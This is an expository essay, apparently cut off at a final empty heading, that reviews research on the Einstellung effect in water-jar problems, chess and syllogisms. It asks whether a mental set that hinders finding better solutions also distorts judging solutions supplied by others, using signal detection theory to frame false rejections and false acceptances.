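# Does a mental set distort judging a supplied solution as well as finding one?

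## Finding a solution and judging one: the two tasks and how a mental set could affect each

A mental set is a readiness, built by past experience, to approach a problem with a familiar method. It usually saves effort, but the familiar method, once it comes to mind, can keep a person from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for attitude. Most research on the effect has been about finding, in which a person has to produce a solution unaided. In judging, somebody else supplies the solution, and the person decides whether it is correct or how good it is.

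Whether a set also distorts judging matters to anyone who uses experts as graders, such as a journal editor, an examination board or a company that pays specialists to mark the output of AI systems. Experts have had the most practice with the familiar methods. If a set only keeps better solutions from coming to mind, an expert may still recognise a good solution that they would never have found. If it also distorts judging, expert graders will mark some correct work as wrong because it is unfamiliar, and adding more graders with the same training will not help much.

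### Luchins's water jars

In experiments published in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a given amount of water using jars of fixed sizes. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes two of his problems. In the first, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solver fills B, pours off 21 to leave 106, then pours off 3 twice to leave 100, so the formula is B − A − 2C. Luchins then gave his volunteers several more problems that the same formula solved, and they became quick at using it.

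The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20. The practised formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3, since 23 − 3 = 20. This is a two-solution problem, meaning that both the familiar method and a better, less familiar one will solve it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, report that over 80% of Luchins's participants missed the short method and carried on with the long one. The short method is not hard to see, since people who met the test problems without the earlier practice almost always used it, according to Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, in *Investigating the effect of Mental Set on Insight Problem Solving*.

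Using the long method does not prove that someone could not find the short one. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that a practised person gets through the long sum in a few seconds and might well lose time by stopping to look for a shortcut. Luchins's one-solution problem is better evidence of inability, because he altered the numbers so that only the short method worked. Sixty-four per cent of the practised participants failed it. Bilalić and colleagues note that 5% failed in a control group that had skipped the practice problems. Some of the practised volunteers gave up and called the problem impossible, which a wish to save time does not explain.

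The habit persisted even after that failure. Of the eleven problems in the full sequence, the seventh, eighth, tenth and eleventh had two solutions, and the ninth had only one. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of answers to the first two-solution pair used the long method, and more than 60% of answers to the last pair still did.

A mental set is hard for the solver to notice. On a two-solution problem, the long method produces a right answer, so the solver has no reason to look for a shorter one. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* distinguishes such problems from those where the trained method fails, treating failure as feedback that forces people to abandon the method.

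When Luchins tried to break the set by telling people "Don't be blind," more than half of them found the short method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). But in the abstract of a 1950 paper, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, a company that distributes ready-made psychology experiments, Luchins and Edith Luchins describe most attempts to prevent or weaken the set as quite ineffective. A warning like this alerts people that there is something to see, but they still have to find it themselves, so the result bears only on finding a solution.

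### What a supplied solution takes away

Solving a problem unaided involves three steps: thinking of a candidate solution, checking it, and accepting or rejecting it. With the jars, someone thinks of "23 − 3", does the subtraction, compares the result with 20, and accepts the solution.

Psychologists have long used a coarser version of this division, between production and judgment. *Production and Judgment Processes in a Word Problem*, Bremer's 1968 doctoral thesis, suggests that judgment can change while production stays the same. Bremer gave students pairs of consonants, such as B and D, and asked for a four-letter word that began with one and ended with the other. Some students were told to give the most common word they could, others the most uncommon. After each problem, most of the groups also ticked every word that had occurred to them on a list of all the possible answers. The instructions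 made no difference to how many common or rare words came to mind, but they made a large difference to the word students finally gave. This evidence is limited because the ticks depend on memory and the students were choosing among their own ideas, not somebody else's.

Supplying a solution removes only the step of thinking of one, which is the step that a mental set impairs according to the usual explanation. As Öllinger and colleagues describe it, cognitive scientists treat a method as a procedure, a collection of rules that apply under certain conditions. Each use strengthens a procedure, and people use the strongest one that fits the situation. They use the long formula on the jar problems because it has just worked several times in a row. Nothing in this account implies that "23 − 3 = 20," once written down, should look less correct to a practised person than to a fresh one. *The Einstellung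 effect in anagram problem solving* likewise defines a mental set by its power to keep people from considering alternative solutions, and a grader who has been given the alternative is already considering it. On these accounts, a mental set should leave judging more or less intact.

One reason to doubt this is that checking takes attention, and a set steers attention. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes eye-tracking work in which people who never switched to a better method kept attending to the elements of the standard one. It also notes that people who thought aloud while solving water-jar problems kept starting with the wrong element. Researchers have seen something similar in the eye movements of chess players. A grader with a set could read every line of a supplied solution and still miss the step that makes it work, or the error in it. Another reason is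 that checking can also require finding something, since the surest way to test a general claim is often to think of a counterexample, and a set might keep that counterexample from coming to mind. However, researchers observed the effect in people who were searching for solutions, so applying it to checking is an extrapolation.

The supplied solution may even create the mental set. Scientific American gives the example of a doctor who inherits a patient along with a colleague's diagnosis. The diagnosis can keep the second doctor from seeing details that contradict it, and accepting it is easier than rethinking the case. Here the familiar idea is also the solution being judged, so the likely error is to accept a wrong solution.

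A set might also change how much proof the grader asks for. The same article retells a story from Stephen Jay Gould's book *The Mismeasure of Man* about the French neurologist Paul Broca. When Broca found that French brains were on average smaller than German ones, he attributed the gap to a difference in body size. Women's brains were also smaller on average than men's, but he didn't make the same correction for them. Each calculation might pass inspection by itself, but correcting one and not the other reveals the bias. Broca was protecting a conclusion rather than a method, so the case is closer to belief bias, the tendency to accept or reject an argument according to whether its conclusion is believable. Still, a grader could treat methods in the same way, accepting a familiar derivation with little checking and demanding every line of an unfamiliar one.

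A mental set might also make an unfamiliar solution feel wrong before any checking begins. Direct evidence for this in mental-set research is thin. The closest finding in Bremer's review comes from experiments by Johnson, Lynch and Ramsey in 1967, in which people judged whether three letters were the correct start to the solution of a five-letter anagram. They judged more accurately when the solution was a common word. So familiarity can affect how people judge material that someone else supplies, at least when the familiarity comes from a lifetime of reading. It is unclear whether ten minutes of practice with a formula would have the same effect. The finding also concerns accuracy, not how the unfamiliar words felt.

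### Two kinds of error, and two reasons for making them

A judge can mark a correct solution as wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong solution as correct (a false acceptance). Counts of these errors alone do not explain why the judge makes them. Someone who rejects many correct solutions may be unable to tell them from wrong ones, or may tell them apart well but apply a strict standard for accepting them.

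Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception and memory, separates the two. Let H be the proportion of correct solutions that a judge accepts, and F the proportion of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. The rate of false rejections is then 1 − H, and the rate of false acceptances is F. The theory assumes that every solution leaves the judge with some impression of correctness, that these impressions follow a bell curve for correct solutions and another of equal width for wrong ones, and that the judge accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. Two quantities follow:

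d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the judge tells correct solutions from wrong ones, measured as the distance between the centres of the two curves. A judge who is guessing has a d′ of 0. Response bias, c, is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting solutions, whatever their merit. It is positive for a judge who leans towards rejection, negative for one who leans towards acceptance and 0 for one with no leaning.

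Suppose three judges each mark 100 correct solutions and 100 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Muddled | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The strict judge rejects half of the correct work, far more than the muddled judge does, but distinguishes correct from incorrect work as well as the ordinary judge. An editor could therefore ask the strict judge to be more lenient, while the muddled judge needs a better way of checking.

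Comparing d′ and c for solutions that use the familiar method with d′ and c for those that use an unfamiliar one can help show how a mental set affects judging. If the set draws attention away from the parts that matter, d′ should fall for unfamiliar solutions. If it raises the judge's standard of proof, c should rise for them and d′ should stay the same. But c would also rise if all unfamiliar solutions, good and bad, felt equally wrong, because a uniformly weaker impression and a higher threshold have the same effect on these measures. The time people spend checking might help separate the two explanations, since someone who wants more proof should check for longer, while someone put off by a feeling may hardly check at all.

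Many of the best-known stories about experts and unfamiliar ideas describe experts rejecting a correct idea. Such a story gives an example of a false rejection but no information about F. Unless we also know how the same experts judged wrong ideas that were just as unfamiliar, we can't tell whether they had trouble distinguishing correct ideas from wrong ones or were strict about accepting either.

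### A direct test

An experiment could settle the question by crossing two factors. Half of the participants would first work through a series of problems that can all be solved by the same method, while the other half would spend the same time on something unrelated. Within each half, some people would then find solutions and others would judge solutions supplied by the experimenter. The supplied solutions would need to be of four kinds, which water-jar problems with a goal of 20 units can illustrate.

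| | Familiar long method | Unfamiliar short method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Jars of 23, 49 and 3: 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 leaves 20 | Jars of 23, 49 and 3: 23 − 3 leaves 20 |
| Wrong | Jars of 23, 50 and 3: 50 − 23 − 3 − 3 leaves 21 | Jars of 22, 48 and 3: 22 − 3 leaves 19 |

If a mental set only keeps solutions from coming to mind, the practised group will find fewer short solutions than the other group but judge solutions just as well. If it also affects judging, the practised group will reject more of the correct short solutions and perhaps accept more of the wrong long ones.

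Water jar problems would make poor material for this experiment. Subtraction quickly settles whether a solution is correct, without any appeal to its plausibility, and 22 − 3 is 19 whatever a person's habits. Nearly everyone would judge nearly every solution correctly, so the scores could fail to show a real effect. The experimenter would need problems that take some effort to check, or a tight time limit. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice with the long method does more harm to later performance. The experimenter could therefore vary the amount of practice to see whether errors in judging solutions increase along with failures to find them. Participants should also say both whether the solution is correct and whether it is better than the long one, because a practised person could accept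 "23 − 3" as correct and still see no point in it.

No study of this form has turned up, though one may well exist in so large a literature. Later accounts of Luchins's work do not describe him showing the short method to people with a set and asking what they thought of it. One episode he recalls in *On Being Wertheimer's Student* comes close. A member of his thesis committee had declared his results impossibly large, so Luchins ran the experiment on one of the professor's own classes. He recalls asking for a show of hands from those who had used the roundabout method, and most of the students had. He does not mention how they judged the direct one. The professor was amazed but went on insisting that there must be an uncontrolled variable. He had been shown a demonstration and did not accept it, but Luchins's is the only account, and nothing ties the professor's doubts to practice with a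 rival method.

The closest study to the judging half of the experiment comes from algebra. Brown, Menendez and Alibali (2018), in *How do people evaluate problem-solving strategies?*, showed 32 undergraduates worked solutions to problems about steadily changing rates. In one, a pump fills an aircraft's tank for 13 minutes at a rate that rises steadily from 30 to 186 gallons a minute, and the task is to find how much fuel goes in. Students most commonly work out the rate for each minute and add up the figures. Two other methods are also correct. One, which is quicker, adds the first and last rates and multiplies by half the time, (30 + 186) × 13/2, which gives 1,404 gallons. The other treats the problem as finding the area of a trapezoid.

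On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the goodness of the minute-by-minute method at 3.79, compared with 2.70 for the quick sum and 2.94 for the area method. They also rated it the slowest of the three and more complicated than the quick sum. Ratings of goodness were related to how common a method was rated and how much sense it was rated to make, and much less to its length or complexity. The students therefore recognized that a solution they were shown was more efficient but still judged it to be worse.

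One would expect that result if familiarity counts in judging, but also if students like to see why a method works, which adding up the minutes makes plain and the quick sum does not. Brown and colleagues did not induce a set, so they could not separate the effect of practice from the merits of the method. They also asked for ratings instead of verdicts, and a student who gave the quick sum a 2 may have been entirely sure that it was right. Because of this, and because they supplied no wrong solutions, their results give neither an H nor an F.

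## Chess: a shorter mate that players missed, and a correct plan they saw and rejected

Chess leaves less room for disagreement about which solution is better than algebra does, where students can reasonably prefer different methods. A checkmate in three moves is plainly shorter than one in five, and anyone who knows the rules can confirm that both work. Chess players also have ratings that measure their playing strength, so researchers can estimate how much a mental set reduces it. The usual scale, Elo, has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, and Grand Masters, the highest rank, have ratings above 2500.

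Bilalić and colleagues summarise early experiments of this kind that the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma published in 1990. He gave 12 players four problems, each solvable with the smothered mate, a well-known way to finish a game. The next position still allowed the smothered mate, but it also allowed two shorter solutions, and ten of the players missed both. Half of the players then practised one of the shorter solutions and half practised the other. When they saw the same position again, each group used the solution it had practised and overlooked the other, so practice had replaced one set with another.

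In another experiment, Saariluoma gave six players positions with both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution made up 67% of their answers and the better one 11%. Six other players of similar strength saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% of their answers were the better solution.

Bilalić and colleagues saw three problems with this work. Saariluoma never gave the players who missed the better solution a version with the familiar one removed, so they may not have known the better solution. He asked players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which left little time for a second idea. Only three of his players had ratings above 2100, so the results were weak evidence about real experts.

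### Two mates on one board

In their first experiment, Bilalić and colleagues used a position where White can force checkmate in two ways. Chess players name each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8. White has a queen on e2, a knight on g5 and a bishop on b2. Black has a bishop on c6 and a king on g8, behind pawns on g7 and h7.

Both solutions begin with the queen moving to e6, which checks Black's king. If the king goes to f8, the knight mates at once by capturing the pawn on h7, so Black does better to go to h8. White can then choose between the two solutions.

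| Move | Smothered mate | Shorter mate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queen to e6, check; king to h8 | Queen to e6, check; king to h8 |
| 2 | Knight to f7, check; king to g8 | Queen to h6; rook to d7 |
| 3 | Knight to h6, double check; king to h8 | Queen takes h7, mate |
| 4 | Queen to g8, check; rook takes queen | |
| 5 | Knight to f7, mate | |

In the smothered mate, White sacrifices the queen on the fourth move. The king cannot take it, because the knight on h6 protects it, so a rook has to, and the rook then fills the king's only free square. The knight returns to f7 and gives mate, because the king's own pieces block its escape. Coaches teach the sequence to young players, and strong players know it by heart.

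The shorter mate depends on the queen's move to h6, which threatens mate by capturing the pawn on h7, with the knight's support, or the pawn on g7, with the bishop's. The g7 pawn cannot take the queen because that would expose the king to the bishop on b2. Black has no single move that stops both threats. If the rook defends g7, the queen mates on h7, and if the king moves to g8, the queen mates on g7.

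For the one-solution problem, the experimenters moved Black's bishop from c6 to h5. From there it guards f7, so the knight can no longer give the smothered mate. The shorter mate still works. Black can now defend h7 by moving the bishop to g6, but White then takes on g7.

The players thought aloud as they looked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. Those who missed the shorter mate then tried the one-solution problem. A separate group of weaker players saw only the one-solution problem, which measured how hard the shorter mate is to find when no familiar mate is available.

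| Rank | Players | Average rating | Found shorter mate, two-solution problem | Found it, one-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 6 | 2554 | 100% | – |
| International Master | 6 | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | 1895 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | 1677 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | 1506 | – | 0% |

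The groups were small. Three of six International Masters and two of 11 Masters found the shorter mate. But every expert who missed it on the first board found it on the second, so they did not miss it for lack of knowledge.

Bilalić and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by comparing experts on the two-solution problem with weaker players on the one-solution problem. International Masters did about as well as Class A players, and Masters about as well as Class B players. Candidate Masters and Class C players all failed. The groups in each pair differ in strength by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, and a player that much weaker almost never wins a game. The last comparison adds little, since two groups can both score zero and still differ in ability.

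A second experiment found a similar gap among 36 new experts, who were given the more natural instruction to find the best move. In one position, White can win material with a familiar knight check or sacrifice the queen and force mate two moves later. Across four positions, 92% of the International Masters and Grand Masters found the best move, compared with 69% of the Masters and 35% of the Candidate Masters. Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47% on the one-solution versions. In a fifth, easier position, all the experts found the best move even though a familiar alternative was available. A mental set therefore interferes most when the better solution is also fairly hard to find.

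The results also suggest that greater expertise partly protects against the effect. All six Grand Masters found the shorter mate in the first experiment, but under the statistical model that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to their results, an average Grand Master has only a 64% chance of finding it.

### Giving up early and looking in the wrong place

Every expert in the first experiment noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. The Grand Masters found the shorter mate after a median of seven seconds, and the players who missed it gave up after eight or nine. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the players who failed were no less motivated than those who succeeded, since they searched for about as long.

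The times on the one-solution problem complicate that conclusion. Candidate Masters took two minutes on average to find the shorter mate on that problem, but on the first board they stopped looking for it after about eight seconds. Many of them would probably have missed it in that time anyway. Part of the effect may come from stopping early, which is easy to do after finding one checkmate. Someone judging a supplied solution doesn't have to search for it, so they don't face that problem.

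The players' eye movements point to a second cause. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded where experts looked while they worked on the same two boards. Their later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describes the result in more detail. The players were Candidate Masters, and a different group saw each board. Nobody found the shorter mate on the two-solution board, while everybody found it on the other.

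The researchers compared how long players looked at squares that matter only for the smothered mate, such as f7 and g8, with how long they looked at squares that matter only for the shorter mate, such as b2, g7 and h6. On the two-solution board, players said they were looking for a shorter mate but kept looking back at the squares for the familiar smothered mate. On the one-solution board, players at first divided their attention evenly between the two sets of squares, then began to concentrate on those for the shorter mate shortly before they announced the answer.

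The set also seems to slow players down even when the familiar solution no longer works. According to the review, experts who had already tried the two-solution board took 78 seconds to solve the one-solution board, while equally strong players who had not seen the two-solution board took 37 seconds. Scientific American, however, gives 37 seconds as the average time five players spent on the two-solution board before settling on the smothered mate. Either two different measurements happened to match, or the magazine attached the number to the wrong board.

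If the set works by steering attention, showing players the shorter mate might undo much of its effect, because seeing the queen move to h6 draws their eyes to the square they had neglected. They would still have to notice the bishop on b2 to understand why the pawn can't capture the queen, and the set might slow them in noticing it. The eye-tracking study cannot settle this, because its players were looking for a solution rather than checking one.

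### Experts who saw the answer

The shorter mate was available on the board, but nobody showed it to the players who missed it and asked whether it worked. Their failure is therefore evidence only about finding a solution, and does not show that they rejected a better one.

Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other experts, whose average rating was 2231, and asked them to predict how many players of each rank would find the shorter mate.

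| Rank | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 86% | 50% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% |
| Candidate Masters | 59% | 0% |

Bilalić and colleagues report that one of the 12 told the experimenters to find a harder problem. "No Master would miss [the shorter solution] in this position," the expert said. According to the statistical model from the same experiment, a player rated 2231 has only about a 3% chance of finding the shorter mate. Most of the 12 would therefore probably have missed it, yet they thought it was easy once they had seen it.

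The same experts also overestimated performance in the second experiment, predicting that 73% of Candidate Masters would find the best moves when only 35% did. People who can see the answer to an anagram similarly underestimate how hard it is to solve. Both are errors in judging how hard a solution is to find, not whether it is correct.

These 12 experts are the most useful group in the experiment for testing whether a set distorts judging. They surely knew the smothered mate as well as the other players did, and they had both solutions in front of them. None of them is reported to have doubted the shorter one, and their predictions make little sense unless they accepted it. This suggests that a familiar mate can prevent experts from finding a better one without preventing them from recognising it.

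But this evidence is indirect, because the experimenters asked for predictions rather than judgments. They also presented the shorter mate as a solution, which may have discouraged doubt. They showed no faulty mates, so we don't know whether these experts would have accepted a wrong solution just as readily.

An anecdote in Scientific American seems to point the other way. When the experimenters told players who had missed the shorter mate that it had been possible on the first board too, the players were shocked. "No, it is impossible," one said, and insisted that the two problems must be different, because such a simple solution would have been obvious.

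This player had just found the same mate on the one-solution board and disputed only the claim that it had also worked on the earlier board. It had, so in a sense the player did reject a correct solution. But the player was relying on memory, and the magazine does not describe anyone setting up the first board again and playing through the moves. The boards also differed, but only in the position of one bishop.

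The player had not noticed the solution and so inferred that it could not have existed. An expert grading an unexpectedly simple answer to a familiar problem could make the same mistake, assuming that the answer must be wrong because they would otherwise have thought of it. The anecdote shows that an expert can reason this way, but we can't tell from one remark how often experts do so or whether they persist after checking the answer.

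### A correct plan that specialists dismissed

The third experiment in the 2008 chess paper comes closer to showing a failure of judging. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one opening (five Grand Masters, four Masters and three Candidate Masters). Each player saw three similar positions in the same order, with Black to move, and had ten minutes to find the best move in each.

In the first position, Black should push a pawn to g5. White captures it with the pawn from f4, which frees e5 for one of Black's knights. The other knight goes to g4, and Black can win back the pawn with a good position. Specialists in the opening know this plan well.

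In the second position, White's bishop stands on e2 instead of d3. From there it can capture a black knight that moves to g4, and a white knight can then come to f3 to defend the extra pawn. Pushing the pawn to g5 is therefore a mistake, and Black should push a pawn to b5 instead. Specialists know this exception too, and all 12 players solved both positions.

The third position comes from a game played in 1991. The bishop is still on e2, but White's knight is on b3 instead of d4, so it can no longer reach f3 in one move. This gives Black time to retreat a knight to h7 and bring it through f8 to g6, where it helps control the dark squares. The same retreat would have been too passive in the second position, but here it makes the push to g5 correct again.

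| Position | White's bishop | White's knight | Push to g5 | Players who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | d3 | d4 | Correct | 12 of 12 |
| Second | e2 | d4 | Wrong | 12 of 12 |
| Third | e2 | b3 | Correct | 4 of 12 |

Four of the five Grand Masters solved the third position, and everyone else failed. The players thought aloud, and most of them mentioned the push to g5 but discarded it because they thought it was bad. The strongest players did not like the alternatives either, so they went back to the push, examined it more closely and realised that the knight's new position had changed the assessment.

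Bilalić and colleagues do not say exactly how many players named the plan, or how many of those failed. If "most" means at least seven of the 12, at least three of the eight who failed, and quite possibly more, considered the right plan and dismissed it.

These players thought of the correct plan but evaluated it wrongly, whereas the players who missed the shorter mate never thought of it. The set also led them to reject a correct solution because of a familiar objection, while in the earlier experiments it had drawn players to a familiar solution. They had always ruled out the push to g5 when there was a bishop on e2, and that rule had given them the right answer only minutes earlier.

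Someone who followed this rule would always reject the push when the bishop was on e2, whether it was wrong or correct. The results fit that pattern, since all 12 players avoided the push in the second position and eight failed to choose it in the third. They do not properly measure sensitivity, though, because the specialists could answer the second position from memory and there was only one test of the exception.

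Also, no comparison group saw the third position without the second. The plan may be hard to assess even for a player with no recent reason to reject it. Stronger players did better, but they evaluate most positions better, so that difference does not isolate the effect of the mental set.

The experiment also differs from judging a supplied solution because the players had to develop the plan themselves. A player who says "perhaps the pawn to g5" may not have seen the knight's route through h7 and f8 to g6 that makes the push work. Some of the specialists might have changed their minds if they had been shown the whole sequence, so some of the apparent poor judgment could be a failure to find the supporting moves.

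However, a player who has to choose a move has a reason to reconsider a discarded idea if nothing else looks good. The strongest players came back to the push this way. A grader who has marked a submission wrong can move on to the next one. Supplying the plan might therefore make some false rejections less likely and others harder to correct. A good test would give specialists the full plan with its supporting moves, mixed in with plausible plans that fail, and ask them to judge each one.

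### When the familiar move is a blunder

In most of the positions so far, the familiar solution was a good one. Sheridan and Reingold tested what happens when it is bad in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013). They recruited 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 novices, who were unrated but active club players. The players had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of 12 positions, four of which were designed to create a mental set.

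Each of those four positions seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's pieces prevented it. In one, for example, White appears to have a smothered mate, but a black bishop on h5 guards f7, as in the earlier one-solution problem. The best move was always elsewhere on the board. The familiar move was still good in the first position, but in the other three it was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position.

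Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the good familiar move. No expert chose a familiar move when it was a blunder, and most novices avoided it too. Players did consider the blunders, since they looked at the relevant corner of the board almost immediately and most said afterwards that they had thought of the familiar move first. Their attention then moved away, whereas players who chose the good familiar move kept looking at it throughout.

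Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, players get feedback that it fails, which gives them a reason to look for another. Such feedback did not help everyone in Luchins's water-jar experiments, where many participants stayed stuck even after the long method stopped working.

Only one position had a good familiar move, and it always came before the three in which the familiar move was a blunder. The positions also differed in other ways, so the quality of the familiar move may not explain the whole difference in results.

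Another limit is that a blunder can only put off players who notice that it is one. In one position from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move loses the game by force, yet only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move. International Masters and Grand Masters also did worst in this position, with 75% finding the best move.

The players' explanations in Sheridan and Reingold also show how judging can affect finding. Of the 16 players who chose the good familiar move, two experts and four novices had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. One expert later admitted being wrong about this. These players had wrongly accepted part of their own solution, and someone who believes they have found a checkmate has no reason to look for a better move. The nine experts who found the best move said they had first worked out that there was no mate in the corner.

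The successful experts also kept looking back at the corner with the familiar move, in short and increasingly frequent glances. Some explained that they were thinking about how the best move would help their pieces there. Players can therefore look at the squares of a familiar solution without being stuck on it, which is a reason for some caution about the earlier eye-tracking study.

### Checking a mate and checking a plan

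The experts who saw the shorter mate apparently accepted it, while most of the specialists who thought of the push to g5 dismissed it at first. The two groups had different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. The mate can be verified by a decisive check, meaning a short procedure that settles whether a solution is correct regardless of how plausible it seems. The plan can't be verified this way, which probably matters a great deal.

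A sceptic can check the mate by going through Black's possible replies. After the queen's first check, the king can go to f8, which allows mate at once, or to h8. After the queen moves to h6, White can mate by capturing on g7 or h7, whatever Black plays. This is true even if the queen's move looks odd or the smothered mate looks nicer, so a player with a strong mental set might take longer to check it but should get the same answer as anyone else.

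The push to g5 leads only to a better position. Seven moves into the line that Bilalić and colleagues give, all the important pieces are still on the board and Black controls the dark squares. Players must judge whether that makes up for White's chances, and they do so using the same experience from which they learned to distrust the push when the bishop is on e2.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they decide which answer to count as correct. An International Master who knew the opening helped Bilalić and colleagues construct and analyse their positions. Sheridan and Reingold asked five strong players to rate each move from 1 to 10 and also consulted two chess programs. The programs play better than any of those experts but can recommend moves whose purpose is hard for people to see. A specialist who doubts the plan can follow the recommended moves to the end and still prefer White.

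## Syllogisms: the same arguments to be produced or to be evaluated

A logical argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so it is either valid or not, whereas chess players can disagree about a plan even after studying it. Psychologists who study reasoning have also given people the same arguments both with the conclusion supplied and with a blank to fill in, a comparison missing from the chess research. The interference in these experiments comes from a belief about the conclusion rather than practice with a method, so the results bear on mental sets only as far as the two kinds of interference are alike.

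A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used two syllogisms with the same premises: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive.

Two syllogisms share the premises that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The first conclusion is that some cigarettes are not addictive. Most people doubt this, but it follows, because the inexpensive cigarettes can't be addictive. The second conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is true but doesn't follow. The premises could still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and then every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

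Evans and colleagues asked students to assume that the premises were true and to accept a conclusion only if it necessarily followed. They ran the experiment three times, with 24, 64 and 32 students.

| Argument | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
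| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions as often as valid ones, and rejected more than half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. This is belief bias. The first experiment embedded the premises in short prose passages, but a group in the second that saw the premises without the passages showed the same bias. In the third experiment, stronger instructions about logical necessity did not remove it.

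### Eight arguments, judged and produced

In *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*, Markovits and Nantel (1989) expected people to be less biased when they wrote the conclusion themselves. Someone given the conclusion "roses are flowers" can judge whether it is true and ignore the premises, but someone who has to write a conclusion needs the premises to produce one.

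The 186 participants, all French-speaking university students, each received one of four questionnaires containing eight syllogisms. Two questionnaires supplied conclusions to judge, and two left space for students to write their own. In one questionnaire of each type, everyday beliefs always favored the wrong answer. Four of its arguments were valid but had a false conclusion: all things that are smoked are good for the health, cigarettes are smoked, so cigarettes are good for the health. The other four were invalid but had a true conclusion: all flowers have petals, roses have petals, so roses are flowers. The two neutral questionnaires kept the same logic but used unfamiliar or made-up subjects, such as "ramadions" instead of cigarettes.

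The belief score is the number of answers, out of eight, that agree with belief. Since the answer that agreed with belief was always wrong, the score is also the number of errors. On the neutral questionnaires, the score counts the same errors on the same logical forms, and so measures how often people make them when belief doesn't favor an answer.

| Average errors | Judging, neutral | Judging, belief-laden | Producing, neutral | Producing, belief-laden |
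|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four valid arguments | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.43 |
| Four invalid arguments | 1.45 | 2.16 | 1.37 | 2.46 |
| All eight | 2.36 | 3.05 | 2.39 | 3.89 |

Belief added 0.69 errors when students judged conclusions and 1.50 when they produced them, but the interaction, which tests whether the two increases differ, was not significant. Markovits and Nantel can therefore claim that belief bias occurs in both tasks. They found no support for their expectation that the bias would be smaller when students produced conclusions, but they also did not show that it was larger.

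They lean towards that claim anyway, because belief had a significant effect on five of the eight items in the producing task and on only two in the judging task. This is weak support, because an item can just reach significance in one task and just miss it in the other even if the effect differs little between them.

The increase in errors was 0.81 larger for producing arguments than for judging them, with a 95% interval, estimated roughly from the published test statistics, of about −0.2 to 1.8. The effects could be equal, or producing could be considerably more vulnerable, but these data are hard to reconcile with judging being much more vulnerable.

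The valid arguments are the closest parallel to a correct solution that looks wrong. Students who judged them made no more errors when the conclusion was absurd than when it was neutral, but students who had to write the conclusion failed more often when it was absurd. We would expect this pattern if supplying a correct answer protects people from rejecting it, but the differences are small and Markovits and Nantel did not test them as a group.

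Other experiments on judging suggest the opposite. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* (Lambell, Evans and Handley, 1999) describes studies from 1992 and 1994 that also included neutral conclusions. People in those studies accepted believable conclusions about as often as neutral ones, and the bias came mainly from rejecting unbelievable ones.

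### Where belief enters when people write their own conclusion

Students' written answers suggest how belief influenced their conclusions. Nothing definite follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals." On the two problems of this form, 59% of answers to the neutral version correctly gave no definite conclusion, compared with 26% for the belief-laden version. When students had no idea what the thing in question was, many wrote that it "may or may not" be a flower.

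Markovits and Nantel propose that people first derive one or more conclusions from the premises, then evaluate them, using belief to settle any uncertainty. On this account, belief bias in producing conclusions is a bias in judging one's own candidates, much like that of the chess specialists who thought of the correct pawn push and discarded it.

If that is right, supplying the conclusion gives little protection against belief bias, because people still have to evaluate the conclusion, and that is the stage belief distorts. On the usual account, a mental set instead impairs finding a solution, which people don't have to do when one is supplied.

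### A comparison with the opposite result

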